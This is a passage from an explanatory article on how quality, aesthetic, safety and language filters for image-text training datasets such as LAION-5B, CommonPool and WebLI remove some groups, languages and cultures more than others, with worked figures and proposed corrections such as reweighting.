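The languages with the next-highest pass rates were Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. Hong and colleagues suggest their similarity to English as a reason. Spanish *guitarra*, for example, shares most of its letters with "guitar", which gives CLIP a usable cue. Across all languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, rarer languages tended to have lower pass rates, which is another example of exclusion amplification.

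Hong and colleagues go too far in extending this criticism to the non-English part of LAION-5B, because LAION selected those pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP. Pass rates for the English model can't show how evenly the multilingual one treats different languages.

To study geography, the researchers compared pass rates by web address ending, such as .uk or .in, across all 12.8 million pairs. Most of the endings with the highest pass rates belonged to Western countries, and most of those with the lowest belonged to non-Western ones. They found a similar pattern in the hosting locations of about 770,000 pairs. The hosting test is weaker, because a Kenyan newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, and large websites may respond from whichever server is nearest to the researcher.

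Language explains part of the geographical gap. When Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with English captions only, the gap shrank and some non-Western places had high pass rates, but many others still had low ones. A plausible reason is that CLIP was trained on fewer examples of their food, clothes, buildings and public figures, so it is worse at matching images of them with captions, even in English. Similarly, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* that OpenAI's CLIP is poor at finding pictures of things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle.

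Pass rates also vary widely by type of website. Hong and colleagues used a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to sort about 94,000 websites into categories. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Stock agencies sell pictures through search, so they have a commercial reason to write captions that list what is visible. The individual sites with the highest pass rates also included many online shops and Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets.

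Popular American and British news sites passed quality filtering much more often than news sites from other countries. But news sites as a whole passed less often than the average for the wider Cloudflare category that includes them, so the filtering seems to favor particular publishers.

### Did group membership cause the exclusion?

Unequal pass rates don't prove that CLIP reacts to the group itself, because pictures of different groups may come from different websites. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the pairs from stock-photo sites and 20% of those from blogs, whoever is in the picture. If half of the men's pictures come from stock-photo sites and the rest from blogs, 40% of them pass. If only a quarter of the women's pictures come from stock-photo sites, 30% pass. The pass rates differ by ten points even though the filter treats men and women identically on each type of site.

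Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a group's pictures may come more often from sites with good alt-text, but they had no practical way to adjust for that across millions of pages. A causal test would change only one thing at a time, for instance by giving photographs of men and women the same caption and comparing the scores.

Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered pairs is trained on fewer pictures of women and fewer Thai captions, but the remedy depends on the cause. If CLIP scores women's pictures lower when everything else is equal, developers need a different filter. If women's pictures more often have poor captions, developers could write new captions and keep the pictures. The cause is fairly clear for languages, because OpenAI's CLIP model had little chance to learn languages such as Thai, but it is still an open question for gender, race and sexual orientation.

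### Filtering for beauty

The filter behind LAION-Aesthetics, called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scores images without using their captions. Christoph Schuhmann built it alone. It passes an image's CLIP vector through a small neural network, which returns a score from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of these, roughly one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or higher. Researchers often use this top group to fine-tune image generators.

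Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings that Schuhmann used to train the predictor. They came from three collections.

| Collection | Images | Where the images came from | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | An English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | Members of the site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | An AI image generator | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
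| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The ratings reflect a narrower range of tastes than one would expect from the number of raters. In the Simulacra collection, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, and most participants probably lived in the United States and Europe, according to its documentation. Most images in the two smaller collections had only one rater each.

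The scores also measure different things. Contest members judged photographs against a theme, and photographs for gloomy themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Schuhmann averaged each photograph's votes, which hides disagreement. He then combined these averages with the enthusiasts' ratings of single pictures. He chose the network by looking at its results, and decided by "subjective taste" to include each collection once.

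To find out whom the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues compared captions above and below 6.5. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a high score occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{word and score}\ge 6.5)}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{score}\ge 6.5)}$$

A positive value means that captions with the word reach the 6.5 cut more often than average. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity words tested, and appeared in 15,706 of the captions above the cut. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative values. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 captions above the cut, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "non-binary" in none. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians reached the cut more often than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

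Some of the comparisons by race mean little. The value for "white" was −0.95, the same as for Latino identity words, but "white" in a caption usually describes a colour. Hong and colleagues dropped the word from their own analysis because it mostly referred to clothing. The value for Latino identity words is based on very few images, since only 26 captions above the cut contained one.

The result for women is more solid, and it runs against the CLIP audit. The CLIP filter removed women's faces at a higher rate than men's, while the aesthetic filter favours captions that mention women. LAION applied its aesthetic filter after a CLIP filter, so the two effects multiply:

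$$R_{\text{final}}=R_{\text{raw}}\times\frac{p_m^{\text{CLIP}}}{p_f^{\text{CLIP}}}\times\frac{p_m^{\text{aesthetic}}}{p_f^{\text{aesthetic}}}$$

The first fraction was about 1.15 in CommonPool. If the second is below 0.87, the aesthetic filter more than cancels the first effect, and women make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the raw pool. Nobody can calculate the second fraction from these audits, because Hong and colleagues counted faces and Taylor and colleagues counted words. A developer who wants to know the combined effect has to measure the same groups after every step.

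More pictures of women don't necessarily mean better representation. The predictor gives high scores to portraits, and Taylor and colleagues argue that it reproduces the male gaze, a term from art and film criticism for showing women as things for men to look at. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the caption counts alone don't establish it because they don't include the women's age, clothing or pose.

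### How much of the museum result is about culture?

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. All but a few of these were paintings, photographs or prints by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. The researchers conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes.

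The scores by department suggest a more complicated explanation.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
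| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have treated as a model for centuries, has the lowest median score and no image above the cut. European sculpture and decorative objects score almost exactly the same as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative objects scores above 6.5, and at that rate a department of 6,191 images would be expected to have none. At a lower cut of 6, a slightly larger share of Islamic art passes (15 of 13,054 images) than of European sculpture and decorative objects (12 of 37,709).

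Much of the museum result seems to reflect the medium of the works, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues raise themselves. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of vases, statues and tools, and high scores to flat pictures of landscapes and people. Of the 177 top images, 72 are oil paintings, 60 are Japanese woodblock prints and 26 are watercolours.

Western origin isn't enough to earn an image a high score from the predictor. WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, allows a partial check of this because its 81,444 images are mostly paintings by Western artists from the 1850s to the 1950s. The predictor favored realistic art in this collection, giving 6.5 or more to 634 of 10,733 realist works but to none of 2,782 abstract expressionist ones. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso.

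These results don't rule out a cultural bias. A fair test would compare works in the same medium with similar subjects, such as Persian and European paintings of people in gardens, but Taylor and colleagues didn't report one. Even if the predictor responds only to medium and realism, it will remove more art from cultures whose best-known works are carvings, textiles or abstract patterns. The name "aesthetics" also makes it unclear what the score measures. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling it a measure of photorealism, which would give developers a better idea of what they are selecting for, although the woodblock prints show that this description isn't exact either.

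### Newer filters that learn what to keep

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly trained models specifically to select data. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) found that a filter's usefulness depends on the quality of its own training data, and that a better image-recognition model is not necessarily a better filter. A CLIP model with ImageNet accuracy 30% lower than OpenAI's could select equally useful data. Replacing even a small part of a filter's curated training data with unfiltered web pairs made it much less useful.

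The best filter in *Data Filtering Networks* was trained on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs. It selected the top 15% of the full CommonPool to form a dataset called DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B.

Fang and colleagues evaluated the filter by accuracy on 38 tasks and reported no pass rates for groups of people or countries. Those rates would be useful partly because the filter learns what counts as a good pair from the curated collection. A public version of the filter learned partly from CC12M, in which Girrbach and colleagues found an even larger share of White people than in LAION-400M. No one has tested whether the filter passes that imbalance on.

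The second reason is that a stricter cut usually increases the effect of a gap in scores. Suppose that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the pass rates are 28.6% and 24.8%, as in the CommonPool example. If the developer raises the threshold until the men's rate halves to 14.3%, the women's rate falls to about 11.8%. Men would then outnumber women by about 72% instead of 64%. This calculation uses the gap from OpenAI's CLIP, and the newer filter's gap may be smaller or larger.

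Some outside evidence comes from *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), in which Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues measured how close 131 CLIP models place the vectors for different groups to those for pleasant and unpleasant words or images. Models trained on data selected by Fang and colleagues' filter had the strongest associations of any dataset family. Compared with models trained on CC12M, they scored 0.608 points higher on the study's scale, and models trained on LAION data scored 0.333 points higher.

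This comparison is weaker evidence against learned filters than it seems, because the datasets differ in much more than their filters. Also, eight of the 26 tests concern harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. More accurate models tend to learn these more strongly too, so part of the 0.608 may be due to the models' accuracy.

Outsiders can't inspect the 357 million pairs used to train the best filter, so the researchers who tried to rebuild it in *Filter Like You Test* (2025) had to use CC12M instead. But Fang and colleagues released DFN-2B, and the pool it came from is public, so anyone could calculate the filter's pass rates as Hong and colleagues did for CLIP. It would be best to do this soon, because 22.3% of the links in CommonPool's 128-million-pair version no longer worked by June 2024, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier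 with Synthetic Data* (2025).

That work uses a newer type of filter, in which a multimodal language model judges each pair. Its researchers suppose that such a filter may favour fluent, readable captions. If so, it could disadvantage people who write in a second language. *Trust the Model* (2025) presents a small model trained on quality scores from 1 to 10 assigned by Google's Gemini. Its standard for a good caption therefore comes largely from Gemini, much as LAION's came from CLIP.

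Nicolicioiu and colleagues use a method called self-filtering, which needs no outside judge. They train a new CLIP model on the whole pool, then use it to score every pair. The software doubles the weight of the top 30%, training continues on this mixture, and the cycle repeats several times. The method never permanently removes a pair, so one that scores low early on can still move into the top 30% later.

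Keeping the unselected pairs and doubling the weight of the selected ones limits how much the selection can distort the data. With pass rates of 28.6% for men and 24.8% for women, men's images would have an average weight of 1.286 and women's 1.248. The men's lead would grow from 42.1% to about 46%, compared with 63.9% under ordinary filtering. The actual pass rates for self-filtering could differ from these and could change from round to round.

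The gain in accuracy is small so far. In the main experiment, with 11.5 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.0% to 9.6% with the top 30%, and the average over 38 tasks hardly changed. Training only on the pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP gave worse results than training on all of them, because training repeated the same few million pairs too often. Deleting the low-scoring pairs reduced both diversity and accuracy, at least on a pool this small.

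Nicolicioiu and colleagues discuss the risk of bias but didn't measure it either. A model that selects its own data tends to pick examples that confirm what it has already learned, which favours majority views. The researchers expect the mixing to reduce this problem but not remove it. They suggest using different thresholds for different subgroups, but a developer would first have to label those subgroups, and automatic labels of race and gender introduce errors.

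## What do safety filters remove, and what do they miss?

Safety filters remove an image-text pair because of its content, even if the caption fits the picture. Developers use classifiers to score images for sexual or violent content, check the text with word lists and classifiers, and compare images against digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. If CommonPool's safety filters removed more pictures of some groups than of others, they did so before Hong and colleagues began counting.

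### Scoring images for sexual content

LAION's classifier is a small neural network that takes an image's CLIP vector and estimates the probability, as a score between 0 and 1, that the image is pornographic or sexualised. To collect training examples, Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images whose vectors were close to those of keywords for five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, explicit drawings and "sexy" pictures. They added images from two art collections, for a total of about 682,000.

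Choosing the classifier's training examples with CLIP could pass CLIP's biases on to the classifier. If CLIP places ordinary pictures of Latina women near pornographic keywords, the search labels those pictures as pornography, and the classifier learns to flag similar ones. Schuhmann and colleagues give overall error rates but not rates for separate groups of people, so their results can't show whether this happened.

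An earlier version, which worked on the pictures directly, caught 96.45% of the sexual images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. For the version that uses CLIP vectors, LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) repeats this figure. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a filter catches sexual images, because if 3% of a dataset's images are sexual, a program that marks every image as safe is 97% accurate.

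The number of false alarms matters more for bias, but the accuracy figure isn't enough to calculate it. The classifier flags about 3% of LAION-5B, or 176 million images. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless images, about 57 million of the flagged images are false alarms, almost a third of the total.

The threshold also affects what the filter removes. LAION recommends removing images that the classifier scores at 0.5 or higher. A lower threshold removes more of the sexual images that the classifier is unsure about, but also more beach photographs, medical pictures and classical nudes.

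### Hateful captions beside harmless pictures

LAION's classifier uses only the image, so a harmless picture passes even if its caption is degrading. In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues used a program that detects hateful text to check 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en. The program rated 6.25% of captions as probably hateful where the classifier scored the image 0.5 or more, compared with 0.24% in the remaining pairs, which a user would keep as safe.

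Removing every flagged image would leave more than half of the hateful captions in place, because the unflagged part of the dataset is so much larger. If the classifier flags 30,000 images in a million pairs, then at these rates the flagged pairs include about 1,900 hateful captions and the other 970,000 pairs include about 2,300. Across LAION-2B-en, over 5 million hateful captions would remain.

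The program produces both false positives and false negatives. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a partisan headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, which many readers wouldn't call hate speech. When the researchers read samples themselves, they found captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures. A model trained on such pairs can learn to associate ordinary pictures of women with sexual violence.

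Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and text together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors, because an image generator for children's stories needs a stricter threshold than one for stock photographs.

CommonPool's creators checked both images and text, but some sexual material got through. Hong and colleagues used Cloudflare's service to classify the websites that about 400,000 of the pairs came from. Of these pairs, 4,104 came from sites classed as unsafe, a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. At that rate, the full 12.8 billion pairs would include about 130 million from unsafe sites, and roughly a quarter of those would also pass a CLIP filter.

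The researchers' range of 129 to 130 million is too narrow. Sampling error alone is about 4 million in each direction, and the real uncertainty is larger because all pairs from one website share a category. Pairs from a pornographic site may also include logos or ordinary portraits. The researchers read the 4,104 texts and found only 211 that were sexually explicit, which corresponds to about 7 million pairs in the full pool. They examined only English text and no images, so the true number of explicit pairs is probably higher than 7 million, though it could still be far below 130 million.

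### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A word-list filter discards any text that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. A list that includes "breast" would remove both pornographic captions and posters for breast cancer screening. Toxicity classifiers instead score the whole text, using patterns from examples that people have labelled, so they can reproduce the labellers' prejudices. Hong and colleagues cite research in which hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

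The best-documented word list is the one used to filter C4, a collection of web text. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that it removed texts with LGBTQ+ identity words more often than other texts, and that it also removed non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same list on newer web pages, along with a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers. It examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

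Among these sentences, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. The slur list showed a small difference in the other direction, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues explain that the slur list contains no vocabulary related to transgender people. The effect of a word list on a group therefore depends heavily on which words its makers chose.

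The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that some filter had already flagged. The percentages therefore show which filter was responsible for the flag, but not how much text about transgender people the C4 list removes overall. A group could have a high percentage even if the filters flagged few of the sentences about it.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share among all flagged sentences may be lower. Even so, the result suggests that these filters remove a lot of text that ordinary readers consider acceptable.

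All of this evidence comes from web text. No comparable audit has measured what word lists remove from image captions, where the problem could be worse. Sexual topics are so common in LAION-400M captions that mention sexual identities that even a filter that made no mistakes would remove many of these captions.

Suppose a term for a sexual identity appears in 1,000 captions, 600 of them for pornographic images, and another identity term appears in 1,000 captions, 50 of them for pornographic images. A filter that removes all the pornographic images and nothing else leaves 400 captions with the first term and 950 with the second. If the filter also uses a word list that includes the first term, it removes the remaining 400.

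The perfect filter reduces association bias but may increase representation bias. A model trained on the remaining pairs no longer learns to connect the first term with pornography, but it has only 400 examples from which to learn anything else about the people the term describes. CLIP filtering, which also removes captions with LGBTQ+ terms at a higher rate, then reduces that number further.

### Fingerprints of known illegal images

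Child-protection organisations maintain lists of hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file, for known images of child sexual abuse. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, are similar for pictures that look alike, so they can also find resized or recompressed copies. Software can compare a dataset with these lists without anyone viewing the images, which is illegal for most people. False alarms are rare, but the method can't find an image that nobody has reported.

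LAION used CLIP vectors rather than hash lists to remove illegal images from LAION-5B. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined how well this had worked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. He started with links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe and checked them with PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, verified the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images with vectors close to those of the verified ones.

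Thiel's search found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel's report calls this a significant undercount, because many links had died, the hash lists were incomplete and the classifier used to narrow the search was imperfect.

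LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on December 19, as the findings became public. It later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication. But 404 Media reports that in August 2022 someone had already used Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, to flag an entry that appeared to concern paedophilia. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry.

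LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. In early 2023, it had calculated hashes for all the images to stop anyone from secretly replacing them. It compared these with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and another 3,114 from Thiel. LAION then removed 2,236 links to matching images.

Exact matching can miss many images, as the counts for each list show. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, or almost half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. LAION would have left those links in place if nobody had searched this particular dataset. About 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, perhaps because the files had changed slightly since LAION calculated its own hashes. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it can be one only for images already on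 the lists. The dataset may also contain altered copies and images that nobody has reported.

LAION therefore also made much broader cuts and offers two versions of the result.

| Version | Additional rule | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Unsafe score above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

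The broader cuts are also meant to hide which links led to abuse images. If LAION had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone with a copy of the old dataset could have found them by comparing the two versions. Because tens of millions of other links are also missing, the comparison is of little use for finding them.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new release but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the re-release, when the company Runway removed it and described this as a planned retirement of old models. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

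It is unclear how much the illegal images contributed to what such models can produce. A model that has learned to depict children and sex separately can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Thiel concludes that the images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies are a particular problem because they reinforce the likeness of individual victims.

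### Why DALL-E 2's filters removed women

Hash matching removed too few pairs from LAION-5B to change how often any group appears. Classifiers remove far more. In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how filtering with classifiers changed the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2.

OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples of each kind. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, even though this caused many false alarms. The company reasoned that it could always train a model on more data later, whereas removing something the model had learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

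OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more images of men than of women, and the copy trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

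OpenAI's filters reduced mentions of "woman" relative to "man" by about 8.5% (0.86 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.915) while deleting only 5% of the data. That is almost two thirds of the effect of CLIP filtering in CommonPool, which reduced the number of women's faces relative to men's by about 13% but deleted 70% of the data. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts words and the other counts faces in a different dataset.

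A drop of 8.5% across the whole dataset seems too small to explain why women almost disappeared from the images of CEOs. The filters may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have amplified the change. OpenAI gives no counts for this test, so it may also have looked at only a few images.

OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters remove more pictures of women than of men. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also be biased and flag harmless pictures of women more readily than those of men, which a better classifier would fix.

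### Reweighting the pictures that remain

To correct for this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had removed disproportionately. It illustrates the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving a dataset that is two thirds cats and one third dogs. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

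With real data nobody has a list of the categories that need correcting, so OpenAI estimated the weights automatically. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and trained a simple classifier, based on a small CLIP model, to guess which dataset each image $x$ came from. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

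The second equality follows from Bayes' rule because the two samples are the same size. The weight is therefore the ratio of how common this kind of image was before filtering to how common it is afterwards. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. During training, the software multiplies by this weight the image's contribution to the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce.

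For the cats and dogs, the calculation looks like this.

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 67% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Dogs | 50% | 33% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 50% |

Dogs again count twice as much as cats, although nobody told the software that the problem concerned dogs.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A very powerful one could learn the exact rule that the filters follow. It would then give every remaining image the same weight, because all of them have become more common by the same factor, and the reweighting would change nothing. A weaker classifier detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, which are what the weights need to correct.

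With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their values in the unfiltered data. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, its images became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown a bias.

Reweighting only undoes what the filters did. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as CEOs, so reweighting moves the filtered model back towards that result, not to an equal split. It also can't restore a kind of picture that the filters removed completely, because there are no examples left to weight. Within those limits it works well for women, because ordinary pictures of women take the place of the sexualised ones that the filters removed.

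The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, for instance for graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect. It reports that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to harmless prompts, and that it added a classifier to check the finished images.

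### The people missing from Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in 2022, more strictly than LAION recommended. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold for LAION's classifier as 0.1 instead of 0.5, so images with even an estimated 10% chance of being sexual were excluded. Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones. That reasoning makes sense if a model that can generate both can also combine them.

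The strict threshold removed much more than pornography. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The model became better at architecture and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter to reduce false alarms, trained the model further on the larger dataset and released it as version 2.1.

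Stability AI didn't publish how many images of people the filter removed or who was in them. If it worked like OpenAI's filters, it removed more pictures of women than of men, but that is a guess, because the classifier and dataset were different. Researchers could check it by labeling the people in a sample of images and using the unsafe scores in LAION's table to compare how many women, men and members of other groups remain at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

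## What happens when only English captions are kept?

Many developers who use LAION or DataComp discard captions that aren't in English. Some use a language detector, while others rely on CLIP filtering, which favours English. Pass rates measure how many Thai or Swahili captions a filter removes, but not whether removing them makes the trained model worse at anything. To test that, researchers have trained the same model with and without the other languages.

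### One model, three versions of the data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of WebLI, Google's private image-text dataset. The first contained only pairs with English captions, the second contained pairs in all languages, and the third was the second with every non-English caption machine-translated into English. The third version lets researchers separate the effect of training on images from more of the world from the effect of training on captions in many languages.

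The researchers trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that learns to classify each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs, counting repeats, and trained three models per version from different random starting points to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

The tests used photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries and Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in homes in 63 countries. They also used GeoDE, which contains photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. The table compares these results with those on ImageNet and on COCO, where the model has to find the right caption for a photograph.

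| Test | English only | All languages | All translated into English | Translated minus English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% | −5.3 |

The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. It labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, for example, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

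Adding captions in other languages without translating them improved the result for household objects by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The tests use English labels, so a model that learned what a stove looks like from Turkish captions may not connect the picture with the English word.

Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects in the poorest homes (under $200 a month) and 62.4% in the richest (over about $2,000), a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data the gap was 27.4 points. It probably narrowed partly because accuracy fell in rich homes, since accuracy dropped on images from North America and Europe while it rose on those from Africa and South America. Most of the gap remained, and removing a language filter can't reduce it much if images of poor households are rare on the web in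 every language, as they may be.

Pouget and colleagues also tested the image vectors without any text. They trained a simple classifier on up to 25 labelled photographs from each country, then used it to predict where other photographs came from. On GeoDE, its accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only model's vectors and 36.5% with those of the model trained on translated data. This is the largest difference in the study, but it's less directly relevant to users, since a model can recognise a Nigerian stove as a stove without identifying the country.

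### Why the usual tests hide the harm

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures. According to *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), 53% of ImageNet's images come from the United States and Great Britain. A developer who picks the filter with the best ImageNet score will therefore see the English-only filter as an improvement and miss the losses on Iranian towers and Nigerian kitchens.

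A multilingual test doesn't necessarily reveal the effect of keeping only English captions. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 images from each of 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers, but Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their three versions when the captions were in English or translated into it. Many of the non-Western images seemed to them to be tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 images from the Arab world showed cars.

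Most of the newer models tested in *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tended to choose an incorrect English caption for a picture over a correct one in another language. Tests in one language at a time can't detect this preference for English. It was strongest in Gemma 3 and weakest in Qwen 3, although the two were about equally accurate when all the captions were in the same language.

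### Global data first, English later

Pouget and colleagues tried to keep the gains on landmarks without losing accuracy on ImageNet. They switched some models from one version of the data to the other during training and trained others on a mixture throughout.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global data only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Translated for five sixths of training, then English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
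| Mixture, five parts English to one part translated | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixture, equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| English for two thirds of training, then translated | 49.2% | 68.4% |

A short English phase at the end restores the ImageNet score, but the model keeps only about 2 of the 5.6 points it had gained on landmarks. The five-to-one mixture does about as well, but it requires training a new model from the start, whereas adapting an existing global model often takes less than a tenth as much training. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) describes a similar mixture for seven Southeast Asian languages, in which regional data improved image search and the general collection CC12M helped preserve broader recognition.

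Pouget and colleagues conclude that a model trained on English data first stays behind on cultural tests even if it later trains on global data. For landmarks, their figures support this only when the second phase is short. Landmark accuracy reached 46.2% when the last sixth of training used translated data and 49.2% when the last third did, which is about the same as using translated data throughout.

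Small corrections at the end of training may also be too weak to remove bias from image generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that cultural bias from open training data persisted in its model after fine-tuning on examples chosen to counter it.

### When translated captions help with English tasks

Nguyen and colleagues found that non-English captions can raise a model's ImageNet score. They translated the captions of 128 million pairs from CommonPool into English and scored every pair again with a public version of Fang and colleagues' learned filter. The top-scoring pairs were mostly English before translation and mostly from other languages afterwards.

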